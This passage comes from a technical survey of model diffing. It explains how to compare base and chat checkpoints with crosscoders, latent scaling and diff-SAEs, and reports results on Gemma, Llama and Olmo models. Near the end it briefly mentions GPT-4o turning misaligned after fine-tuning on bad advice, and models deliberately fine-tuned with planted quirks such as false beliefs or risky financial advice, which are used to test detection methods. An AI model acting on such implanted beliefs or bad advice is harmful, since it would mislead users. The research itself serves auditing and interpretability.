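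Other behaviour changes later in training. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think 32B had a safety score of 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 65.3 after preference optimisation. The score rose to 68.8 in the first release, after reinforcement learning, and to 83.6 when the team extended that training. A researcher studying what drove this last rise would do better to start from a post-trained checkpoint than from any base model.

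The fine-tuned checkpoint can also take the place of the chat model. Comparing it with the released base leaves out reinforcement learning on maths and code, so it comes closest to showing what a developer's example conversations did. Another reason to separate the stages is that they can have opposite effects. In the models Li and colleagues studied, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation spread activations over more directions, while reinforcement learning with checkable answers concentrated them again. A single diff between the base and final models would show only the net result.

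Ai2 publishes separate checkpoints after each training stage for both sizes of Olmo 3 Think and for the 7B Instruct model. Li and colleagues used equivalent checkpoints for Tülu 3.1, an 8B assistant that Ai2 built on Llama.

### Models from before ChatGPT

Web crawls may have brought chatbot output into the data for Olmo 3's first training stage. A base model trained on data from before ChatGPT, such as LLaMA 1, avoids this problem. Pythia is often more convenient because EleutherAI published checkpoints from throughout training for models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. OpenAI's davinci-002 can't be used for model diffing because its weights are not public.

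An old base model and a modern chat model differ in nearly everything. They have different tokenizers, so their activations don't line up token by token, and they often have different architectures and sizes. The older model is also usually much weaker, so it may lack a concept for reasons unrelated to chat data. For example, it may not have learned enough chemistry to represent the danger in a question. A dictionary trained on such a pair would find many model-specific latents, but hardly any of them would be evidence about chat data.

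An old model is more useful for checking whether a behaviour can occur without chatbot data. If it declines a harmful request, training on chatbot output isn't necessary for declining, though it may make declining more common. Even a pre-ChatGPT model was trained on some dialogue, such as interviews and forum threads.

A researcher could also post-train an old base on modern conversations and compare the two models. That would directly answer the question about a clean base, but only for a weak one. Mao and colleagues found that early OLMo 2 checkpoints barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers, so a small response to post-training may reflect the base's limited ability.

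### A control without dialogue

The most informative reference is a control model that the researcher trains for the comparison. Starting from the last stage-one checkpoint, the researcher repeats the later stages with the same number of tokens, learning rates and context extension, but without the chat data. Comparing this control with the real chat model comes close to showing what all the deliberately added chat data changed. If the researcher also gives the control the same post-training, the result shows how that post-training changes a clean base.

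Laubrock used a small version of this design. He fine-tuned models on two datasets that were identical except that one included 2,000 extra news texts, each correctly labeled as written by a human or an AI. The extra examples improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages and reversed its judgments of chat messages. Because nothing else differed, Laubrock could attribute both changes to the added data, which no comparison of public checkpoints would have allowed.

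At the training speed and GPU price that Ettinger and colleagues give, 100 billion tokens of mid-training for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 3,600 GPU hours and cost around $7,000. Removing chatbot output from the web pages would mean repeating the first stage too, which would cost more than $400,000, and nobody has a reliable way to find all the pages that contain it.

The control still differs from the original in what replaces the chat data. Replacing it with more web pages would leave the control worse at maths, since thinking traces improve maths scores, while replacing it with more maths would give the control skills that the original lacks. If nothing replaces the chat data, the control's training would be shorter. The researcher has to choose one of these options and report the choice.

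Ai2 has already published something similar. The Olmo 3 7B checkpoints include three experimental runs. Each continued from a stage-one checkpoint at 2 trillion tokens, with 100 billion tokens of a different mid-training mix. One run used the final mix. Another left out the instruction and question-answering data and used more maths, code and thinking traces instead. The third used more web pages, questions and instructions, and no maths, code or thinking traces.

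The run without instructions is the nearest public substitute for a control. It is best compared with the run on the final mix, because both had the same starting point and the same amount of training. It is far from a perfect control, because chat models wrote many of its thinking traces and some of the maths data in Olmo 3's mid-training consists of conversations about solutions. The two runs also differ in ability as well as in exposure to chat data. The run without instructions scored 60.8 on maths against 57.3 for the final mix, but 65.9 against 73.1 on questions that require a written answer. To compare chat models, the researcher would have to post-train both runs.

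The experiment that removed instructions and thinking traces together would make a better control, but Ai2 does not list it among the published checkpoints.

### Which checkpoint to use

For a model with a well-documented base, such as Olmo 3, it makes sense to start with the released base and add the checkpoint from the end of stage one if the conclusion depends on where a concept came from. For a model with no public intermediate checkpoints, such as Gemma 2, the released base is often the only practical choice, and the researcher should limit the claim to post-training.

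| Aim | Comparison | What else could explain a difference | Models that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find what post-training changed | Released base and chat model | Reinforcement learning on maths or code; long-context training in GLM 4.5 | Most open families, though not Qwen 3 32B |
| Find what example conversations changed in an existing base | Released base and supervised fine-tuning checkpoint | Maths and code among the fine-tuning examples | Olmo 3, Tülu 3.1 |
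| Find what preference optimisation and reinforcement learning changed | Supervised fine-tuning checkpoint and final model | New maths and code skills | Olmo 3, Tülu 3.1 |
| Estimate what all added chat data changed | End of first-stage pretraining and chat model | Maths and code data, learning rate, context length, general ability | Olmo 3, Trinity Large; Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 if their records are clean |
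| Separate long-context effects from the rest | End of mid-training and released base | Repeated mid-training data; averaged weights in Olmo 3 32B | Olmo 3 |
| Check whether a behaviour needs chatbot data | Behaviour of a pre-ChatGPT base, without a dictionary | Size, ability, older forms of dialogue | LLaMA 1, Pythia |
| Measure what all added chat data changed | Purpose-trained control and chat model | Replacement data; chatbot output in web pages | None ready-made; Olmo 3's run without instructions is the closest |
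| Find what post-training would do to a clean base | Purpose-trained control before and after the same post-training | Replacement data; chatbot output in web pages | None ready-made; Olmo 3 has the data and code to build one |

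## Training the dictionary and scoring its latents

After choosing two checkpoints, the researcher trains a crosscoder on their activations and scores how specific each latent is to one model. Both the training method and the score can make a concept look new when the base model already had it. Minder and colleagues studied this problem on Gemma 2 2B, and most of the formulas and numbers in this section are theirs.

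### The crosscoder in equations

For each token, hᵇ stands for the base model's activations at the chosen layer and hᶜ for the chat model's. The encoder turns them into a single strength for each latent j:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼᵇ · hᵇ + eⱼᶜ · hᶜ + aⱼ)

The weights eⱼᵇ and eⱼᶜ and the constant aⱼ are learned in training. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Two decoders then rebuild the activations of each model:

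ĥᵇ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᵇ + constant

ĥᶜ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᶜ + constant

Here dⱼᵇ and dⱼᶜ are the latent's directions in the base and chat models. Both lines use the same strength fⱼ, so only the directions can differ.

Training minimises the reconstruction loss, which is the average length of the two errors:

½‖hᵇ − ĥᵇ‖ + ½‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. With this loss alone, the crosscoder could use thousands of latents for every token, and few of them would match a recognisable concept, so training must also keep the number of active latents small.

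The original crosscoder by Lindsey and colleagues did this with an L1 penalty, which adds a term to the loss:

μ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜ‖)

The researcher sets μ, and a higher value leaves fewer latents active.

BatchTopK has no such penalty. It computes fⱼ(‖dⱼᵇ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜ‖) for every latent on each of the n tokens in a batch, keeps the strengths that give the n × k largest values, and sets the rest to zero. If k is 100, an average of 100 latents are active per token, though a complicated token can have more. A small extra loss term trains latents that have stopped activating to reconstruct the remaining error, which brings some of them back into use. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so the result for one token no longer depends on the others in the batch.

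### The relative norm difference

The usual score for a latent compares the lengths, or norms, of its two directions:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖dᶜ‖ − ‖dᵇ‖) / max(‖dᶜ‖, ‖dᵇ‖))

The score is 0 if the chat direction has zero length, 1 if the base direction does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, about 100 of which were active on an average token.

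| Group | Δ | What this means for the lengths | L1 latents | BatchTopK latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | Chat direction at most a fifth as long as the base direction | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | Shorter direction at least four fifths as long as the other | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | Base direction at most a fifth as long as the chat direction | 3,176 | 134 |
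| None of these | – | – | 15,546 | 11,216 |

The label "chat-only" is therefore approximate. The highest score among the BatchTopK latents that Minder and colleagues describe is 0.953, so that latent's base direction is still nearly a tenth as long as its chat direction. Gemma's chat model also has larger activations overall, so even latents that matter equally to both models tend to score a little above 0.5.

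Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the length of a latent's direction in one model by the sum of its lengths in both models. A latent at the chat-only cut-off of 0.9 would score 0.83 on their scale, so applying the same cut-off to both scores would produce different groups of latents.

### Why shared concepts can look new

The L1 crosscoder has more than twenty times as many chat-only latents as the BatchTopK crosscoder, although both compare the same two models. Minder and colleagues trace most of the excess to two artefacts of the L1 penalty.

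Complete shrinkage happens when the L1 penalty removes a base direction that was still useful. Suppose a latent's chat direction has length 1 and its base direction has length 0.1. The crosscoder's penalty depends on the sum of the two lengths, 1.1, and removing the base direction lowers that sum by 0.1. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the joined activations would instead use the length of the joined direction, √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and removing the base direction would lower this by only about 0.005. The crosscoder's penalty is useful when the base model lacks the concept, because it removes a meaningless remnant. But it can remove the direction for a concept that the base model has in a weaker form. The crosscoder then fails to reconstruct that part of the base model's activations, which leaves the concept in the reconstruction error.

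In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose the concept is active with strength 3 and its direction has length 1 in both models. A single shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty, before multiplication by μ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction add 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1), which is also 6. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so their L1 loss is the same. BatchTopK favours the shared latent because it limits the number of active latents, and the shared solution uses one instead of two.

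The two models may also use a concept in overlapping but different sets of texts. The clearest dictionary would then have three latents, one for texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's remaining texts. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with only two latents, and its "chat-only" latent will then be active on many texts where the base model also uses the concept.

Minder and colleagues looked for such cases in their L1 crosscoder by comparing the directions of chat-only and base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. The chat model seems to have kept the base model's representations of those concepts and begun to use them in other contexts. Training did cause this change, but describing it as a new concept is misleading.

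### Latent scaling

Because the length of the base direction is unreliable, Minder and colleagues introduced latent scaling, which checks directly whether a latent helps to explain the base model's activations. Take a latent's chat direction d and its strengths fᵢ on a large number of tokens i. The method finds the multiplier β that brings β fᵢ d as close as possible to a model's activations yᵢ, by minimising

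Σᵢ ‖β fᵢ d − yᵢ‖²

Multiplied out, this is β²‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ² − 2β Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ), plus a term that doesn't depend on β. Setting the derivative to zero gives

β = Σᵢ fᵢ (d · yᵢ) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fᵢ²)

The researcher computes β once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, then divides the first by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is almost absent from the base model on those tokens, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both models. The base value alone is not enough because concepts share dimensions of the activations, so even a new latent can overlap slightly with an old one.

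For example, suppose d has length 1 and the latent is active with strength 1 on 100 tokens. The chat model's activations contain the concept with magnitude 5 on all 100 tokens, and the base model's contain it with the same magnitude on 30 of them. Then β is 5 for the chat model and 1.5 for the base model, and the ratio is 0.3. The ratio would also be 0.3 if the base model had the concept on all 100 tokens with magnitude 1.5. An intermediate ratio can therefore mean either that the base model uses the concept less often or that it represents the concept more weakly.

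The formula also measures the concept only along the chat model's direction, so if the base model represents the same concept along a very different direction, the ratio will be low and the concept will wrongly appear new.

Minder and colleagues compute two more ratios to tell the two artefacts apart. For the error ratio, yᵢ is a model's activations minus the contributions of all other latents. A high value points to complete shrinkage, because the concept is present in the base model's activations but missing from the crosscoder's reconstruction. For the reconstruction ratio, yᵢ is the crosscoder's reconstruction itself, ĥᵇ or ĥᶜ. A high value points to latent decoupling, because other latents already reconstruct the concept for the base model.

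A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. These thresholds are a judgement call, and latents can pass them by very different margins. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratio is 0.06 for a latent that responds after the model has refused a request and 0.43 for one that responds to personal questions. The second latent's activation reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?", so it may partly detect a more general idea of fear or feeling, which a base model would also have.

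### How many latents survive

Latent scaling overturned most of the L1 result. The table gives Minder and colleagues' figures for five pairs of models. A latent counts as false here if its direction lengths mark it as exclusive to the fine-tuned model but its scaling ratio is above 0.6. In the last two pairs, the reference model had already been post-trained, and the fine-tuned model was produced by training it further to specialise in medicine or reasoning.

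| Comparison | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false | Latents with ratios below 0.4, L1 / BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 0.7% | 201 / 979 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% | 765 / 1,263 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% | 236 / 517 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | – | 21 / 55 |
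| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model and further-trained version | 59 | 98% | 0 | – | 0 / 2 |

BatchTopK is the better choice, but its errors in the two Llama pairs are a good reason to run latent scaling as well. The last column also shows that the norm cut-off is strict. In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, 979 latents have ratios below 0.4 and 301 have ratios below 0.2, but only 134 count as chat-only by the norm cut-off.

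A claim such as "chat training added 134 concepts" therefore depends heavily on the chosen cutoff. Publishing the counts at several cutoffs would be more informative, especially when comparing two reference checkpoints, because many latents could move from just below a cutoff to just above it.

The surviving latents are also easier to understand. Minder and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from examples, then tested whether the description identified new examples. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents most affected by the two artefacts scored worst on this test. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, interpretability hardly varied with the scaling ratios. In Dumas and colleagues' example, the BatchTopK latent for false statements had an activation of 48 when the user wrote that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 when the user wrote that it is in Paris.

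These experiments need only modest compute for a small model. Minder and colleagues estimate that reproducing their Gemma experiments takes about 180 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and that training one crosscoder takes about 10 hours on the older A100. Training can still fail because of ordinary setup choices. The starting length of the directions was crucial, and for Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues also had to start k at 1,000 and lower it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps to keep latents from falling out of use.

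### Whether the latents explain the chat model's behaviour

A latent can be absent from the base model and still have no effect on what the chat model writes. To test for an effect, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the contributions of selected latents and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the unmodified chat model, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

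They ran the test on 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. The baseline was the KL divergence with unaltered base activations. Using every latent in the dictionary, by replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model with its reconstruction of the chat model, reduced the divergence by 59% over whole replies and by 78% over tokens 2 to 10 of each reply. They left out the first token to allow a fair comparison with a later test on template tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 penalty mainly harms the classification of latents rather than the information they hold collectively.

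The early tokens are worth examining separately because the two models differ most there. Without any added latents, the divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine tokens as over whole replies. An assistant's opening words often determine whether it answers, refuses or asks for more information, and after that both models can use the text so far to predict much of what follows.

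To test whether Δ identifies latents that matter, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, as many as the L1 crosscoder has chat-only latents. The top half reduced the divergence over the first nine tokens by 50%, and the bottom half by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with higher Δ reduced the divergence no more than those with lower Δ, and sometimes less. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result, so a researcher who already has an L1 crosscoder can still use it.

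Most of the latents behind the 50% figure are ones that the base model also uses to some extent, since the top half contains 1,588 latents and only 134 pass the chat-only cut-off. The figure therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the chat-only latents. When Dumas and colleagues kept only crosscoder latents with scaling ratios below 0.3 or 0.6, they recovered roughly 10–20% of the divergence. Much of the difference in behaviour seems to lie outside the latents that look specific to the chat model.

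Some of the difference between the models lies outside the dictionary. Minder and colleagues repeated the test with the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Over whole replies, this error reduced the divergence slightly more than the reconstruction did, but over the first nine tokens it reduced it less than half as much. The list of chat-only latents is therefore a better guide to how a reply begins than to how it continues, and finding no latent for a behaviour doesn't show that training left it unchanged.

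### Which text to run through the models

A dictionary can only contain concepts that occur in its training text. Minder and colleagues combined web pages from FineWeb with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Jiralerspong and Bricken used equal amounts of the same two sources. Few of the concepts an assistant needs would be active often enough in web pages alone for the crosscoder to learn them. A dictionary trained only on conversations would have little room for everything else the models represent, and the researcher couldn't tell whether a latent also responds to ordinary prose.

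The replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many different chatbots and are not what Gemma would have written, so Minder and colleagues had Gemma write its own replies for the main patching test. They got similar results when they repeated the test for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Choosing a format for the conversations is harder. A base model trained on dialogue may still not process the official template as dialogue, so some latents may look chat-only even though the base model also represents their concepts. Plain labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" reduce this problem, but they differ from the chat model's usual format, so some of its usual concepts may be weaker or absent.

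Template tokens matter in the published results. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on them. Minder and colleagues also repeated the patching test using the chat model's activations at template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the top half of the latents did. Since these tokens come just before the reply, the chat model may use them to collect information about the request.

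We can't infer from the 40% how many of those latents represent new concepts. A latent that activates at the end of a user's message when the user asks for a summary depends on both the message's meaning and the token. But the base model might recognise the same request if it were followed by a line of ordinary text instead of an unfamiliar symbol.

Minder and colleagues also examined an L1 crosscoder that others had trained on the same layer of the same models without Gemma's official template. Of its 16,384 latents, 265 (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 crosscoder. They suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both help explain the difference. Nobody seems to have trained two crosscoders that differ only in the template, so we don't know how much each contributed.

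Some of the template tokens had very different embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at a model's input) in the two Llama models. As a compromise, the researchers replaced several of these tokens with line breaks and rows of hash signs, which had certainly appeared in both models' training data.

Whichever format the researcher chooses, both models should receive exactly the same tokens, including labels, line breaks and any system message. If each model received the format it knows best, the activations would no longer match position by position, and a crosscoder would mix the effects of training with the effects of different input.

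Latent scaling can check the choice of format with little compute. It has a closed formula, so the researcher can recompute the ratios on new text without retraining the crosscoder. It makes sense to compute them once with the official template, once with plain labels and once on the user's message alone. If a latent has a ratio near 0 with the template and near 1 with plain labels, the base model probably has the concept and the template was hiding it. For Olmo 3, one format should separate messages with blank lines, as its mid-training data did. The encoder may be less accurate on a format it was not trained on, so it would be wise to check the reconstruction error too.

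### The preference for shared latents

The L1 artefacts make too many latents look new, but crosscoders also have an opposing bias towards shared latents. A shared latent takes up one place in the dictionary but improves the reconstruction of both models. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared latent lowers the loss by 0.6 for each model, or 1.2 in total, while a chat-only latent lowers it by 1.0, only for the chat model. BatchTopK keeps the shared latent, even though the chat-only latent is more useful for understanding the chat model.

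Dumas and colleagues conclude that a concept found in only one model has to be disproportionately important to get its own latent. In their crosscoder, chat-specific latents were active on more tokens than shared ones. A concept the assistant uses only in rare situations could easily be missing from the dictionary, or could be part of a broader latent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken saw the same bias in a test where they knew which concepts the models shared. They generated synthetic activations for two simulated models from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the models. Every type of crosscoder they tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones.

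Minder and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward shared latents by selecting the top latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents but also more latent decoupling, and the number that passed latent scaling did not increase. They suspect that the bias protects BatchTopK from the artefacts of the L1 penalty.

A small number of chat-only latents can result from the method's bias or from the base model having already learned the concepts from chat data. When comparing two reference checkpoints, researchers should keep the dictionary size, k, the layer and the training text the same, so that the bias is at least similar in both crosscoders.

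### Autoencoders in place of a crosscoder

The crosscoder may not be necessary if latent scaling is mainly what identifies new latents. Dumas and colleagues trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone, then used latent scaling to pick out the latents that explain little of the base model's activations. This method found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did, and these were active about as often as shared latents.

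This method still has to describe the whole chat model before finding the part that changed. It also tends to miss concepts that the chat model inherited from the base model and now uses in new contexts, because one latent covers both uses. A crosscoder can give the new use its own latent.

They also trained a diff-SAE, a sparse autoencoder whose input is the difference hᶜ − hᵇ. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the dictionary needs to represent only what changed. In the patching test, the diff-SAE's reconstruction recovered 88% of the KL gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. The diff-SAE's error recovered only 30%, while the crosscoder's error recovered as much as its reconstruction did.

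The diff-SAE did better even though it explained 82% of the variation in its input, compared with 91% for the chat-model autoencoder. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that some of the difference between the models' activations is noise with no effect on behaviour. The result also suggests that reconstruction quality alone is a poor basis for choosing a dictionary.

The diff-SAE kept its advantage when the researchers used only the latents that latent scaling marked as specific to the chat model. With limits of 0.3 and 0.6, it recovered between 40% and 60% or more of the gap, several times as much as the crosscoder. The diff-SAE also had far more such latents, so the researchers trained a much smaller one with 2,304 latents. It still recovered 37% of the gap with the 0.3 limit, 55% with the 0.6 limit and 82% with all its latents.

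A diff-SAE gives less information about where a concept came from. The difference is 1 whether a concept's magnitude rises from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3. The concept is new only in the first case, but the two cases look alike in the dictionary until the researcher applies latent scaling. A diff-SAE also has no latents for what the models share, where we would expect to find most of what the base model learned from earlier chat data.

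Dumas and colleagues got worse results when they started from the base model. They trained an autoencoder on its activations, applied it to the chat model and looked for latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but couldn't interpret the ones they found. OpenAI researchers had successfully used a similar approach to study a model that misbehaved after narrow fine-tuning. Dumas and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the different result, including template tokens, a weak autoencoder and a larger difference between base and chat models than narrow fine-tuning produces.

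### Crosscoders with reserved latents

Two crosscoder variants try to remove the preference for shared latents by deciding in advance which latents can be shared. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary of their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder into three parts, one for each model and one for both. For a base and a chat model, the reconstruction loss would be

‖hᵇ − ĥᵇ‖² + ‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖²

where ĥᵇ uses only base and shared latents and ĥᶜ only chat and shared latents. An exclusive latent has a direction in one model and none in the other, so improving the reconstruction of the other model can't turn it into a shared one.

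In the experiment with made-up activations, this crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard one, particularly when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, but it usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because in a safety audit, missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. False positives are more of a problem when studying what chat training added, because they inflate the number the researcher wants to measure.

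They also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B chat model with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the latent's direction, and added the direction to each model's activations. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. More of the latents from the dedicated crosscoder had effects that didn't transfer to the other model, though most exclusive latents still didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour.

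The number of exclusive latents means little here because the researcher sets it before training. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the dictionary for these latents in their main experiments, and with that setting two nearly identical models would have the same number. They also report that the method can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments they found "mirror features", which are similar latents in the exclusive parts of the dictionary for both models. This looks much like latent decoupling, and it is a serious drawback for comparing a base model with its own chat version.

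Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address fine-tuning directly. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents, but allow more of these to be active at once than of the others. They then add a loss term for the difference between the two models:

‖(hᶜ − hᵇ) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼᶜ − dⱼᵇ)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so those latents have to account for the difference between the models. In effect, the method adds the aim of a diff-SAE to a crosscoder. Some of the training text is prompts followed by a reply from either the original or the fine-tuned model. Both models process both kinds of reply, which makes small but regular differences between them easier to detect.

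Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents with the most extreme direction lengths. In all ten cases, at least one of these latents changed the relevant behaviour when they added or subtracted its direction, or had strongest examples that clearly matched the fine-tuning. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on at most five models.

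They also trained the Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so any latent that seemed exclusive to one copy would be a false positive. All the non-shared latents scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on the scale that divides a latent's length in one model by the sum of its lengths in both, where 0.5 means equal lengths. This test is useful for any crosscoder because it shows how much the scores vary when the models are identical.

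Even a latent that passes these tests may not represent a new concept. Adding the direction for harmful advice to the original model made it give harmful advice too, and Kassem and colleagues infer that the ability was already present but normally inactive. Most of their fine-tuned models started from chat models and differed from them in one narrow way. Turning a base model into an assistant changes far more, so the ten successes don't show how well the method would work for comparing a base model with its chat version.

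A BatchTopK crosscoder with latent scaling is the best-tested of the methods that show what a base model and its chat version share as well as how they differ. A diff-SAE is worth training on the same activations, because it captures more of the difference in behaviour. If a concept appears in only one of the two dictionaries, the researcher should check it on text written to test for that concept before claiming that chat training added it or left it unchanged.

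## How earlier chat data changes the result

A well-trained dictionary with accurate scores can still give a misleading picture of chat training if the base model has already learned from chat data. No published crosscoder study seems to have compared the same chat model with both a base model trained on chat data and a reference model that wasn't, so nobody knows how large this effect is. The argument for it is based on how crosscoders work and on experiments that had other aims.

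### One latent, two references

A latent that detects when a user wants a shorter answer might have a direction of length 1.0 in the chat model. The length might be 0.6 in the released base, which trained on instructions during mid-training, but only 0.05, little more than noise, in a clean reference.

When the chat direction is the longer of the two, the relative norm difference simplifies to

Δ = 1 − ‖dᵇ‖ / (2‖dᶜ‖)

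The score is therefore 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70 with the exposed base and 1 − 0.05/2 = 0.975 with the clean reference. Latents count as chat-only at 0.9 or above, so this one is listed as added by chat training only if the researcher uses the clean reference.

With the exposed base, the latent isn't in the shared group either, because that group ends at 0.6, so it belongs to no group. Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents and acknowledge that they left even the shared and base-only ones relatively unexplored. A researcher who did the same would not examine this latent.

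The cut-off also leaves out part of what post-training did. The direction grows by 0.95 from the clean reference to the chat model, and 0.4 of that growth (about 42%) comes after the released base. The chat-only count for the released base includes none of this later growth, while the count for the clean reference includes the whole concept as new. Subtracting one count from the other therefore doesn't give the number of concepts the model learned before post-training.

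Latent scaling would not return the latent to the list of those new to the chat model. If the base model has the concept along the same direction at 60% of the strength, the base-to-chat ratio is correctly about 0.6. Latent scaling can identify concepts that a dictionary wrongly labels as new, but it can't show when the base model learned them.

The example keeps the latent fixed and changes only the reference. In practice, a researcher trains a new dictionary for each pair of models, and a latent in one dictionary may have no counterpart in another. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make this point about two crosscoders they trained, each pairing the same base model with a different fine-tuned version. Feature 2026 in one need not match feature 2026 in the other, since each crosscoder may learn an entirely different set of directions. The concept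 of wanting a shorter answer might have one latent in one dictionary and be spread over three in the other. The numbers above therefore only illustrate the scoring rule.

### How exposure hides change

Post-training may only strengthen a concept that the base model already had, and the growth from 0.6 to 1.0 could be an example. Such changes can greatly affect behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a dictionary of two million latents for a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. After fine-tuning on bad advice, some of the latents whose activity fell most were related to helpful assistant personas, and OpenAI found that they were causally linked to aligned behaviour. Because these latents came from the base model's dictionary, a search for concepts that exist only in the fine-tuned model would have missed them. Chat training may well strengthen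 such latents, but that is an inference.

The chat model may also use an old concept in response to new inputs. Suppose the latent is active on 100 tokens in the chat model. The base model represents the concept just as strongly on 60 of them but misses the other 40, where the user only hints at being in a hurry. The crosscoder has to use one length b for the base direction on all 100 tokens. With a squared-error loss and no sparsity penalty, the best length minimises

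60(1 − b)² + 40b²

which gives b = 0.6. The score is 0.70 again, although no concept became stronger and the model only learned more occasions for using it. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher can project the base model's activations onto the latent's direction one token at a time. Values near 0.6 on every token suggest that post-training strengthened the concept, while a mixture of values near 0 and near 1 suggests new triggers.

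Minder and colleagues can't distinguish latents that the model learned in chat-tuning from existing ones that became active in different places. They list this among the significant limitations of their work and say that the crosscoder architecture has no mechanism for making the distinction. The problem affects even the latents that pass all their tests. It probably matters more when the base model has already been trained on chat data, which gives it more concepts about dialogue for post-training to redirect.

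A concept the base model already has can also look new if the fine-tuned model uses it in new contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues give the example of a base-model feature for an assistant refusing a request, whose fine-tuned version also takes in context from the user's prompt. When they simulated concepts that two models rarely used at the same time, the crosscoder represented them as exclusive latents, in similar numbers for each model. A shared concept may therefore appear as one latent with an intermediate score if the models' uses of it overlap a lot, or as two latents that both look exclusive if they overlap little.

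A concept can also stay the same at the layer under study while later layers use it differently. For example, both models might represent a question as dangerous at layer 13, but the base model answers it and the chat model refuses. The latent would score 0.5, and a crosscoder for that layer would not reveal the change. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines the last step, in which the unembedding turns a model's final activations into a score for each possible next token. The researchers fitted one dictionary to the unembeddings of many pretraining checkpoints, giving each feature a separate direction for each checkpoint. The length of a direction determines how far the feature moves the scores for a given internal state, so they could track the feature's influence during training. They studied pretraining, so the idea that chat training can change the output in the same way is an inference.

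Some changes in how a model uses a concept do show up in the dictionary, because a latent's two directions can have equal lengths but point different ways. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions had very low or even negative correlation. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an existing concept in a new way, but had not investigated this in depth. A score based only on lengths misses these latents. They may not all be interesting, since Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents of this kind often respond to single tokens in specific contexts.

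The crosscoder's bias toward shared latents can also hide change, especially when the dictionary is small. In a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents were active more often, which is a sign of this bias. Real dictionaries look like the second case. When the team compared a smaller Claude model with its fine-tuned version, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

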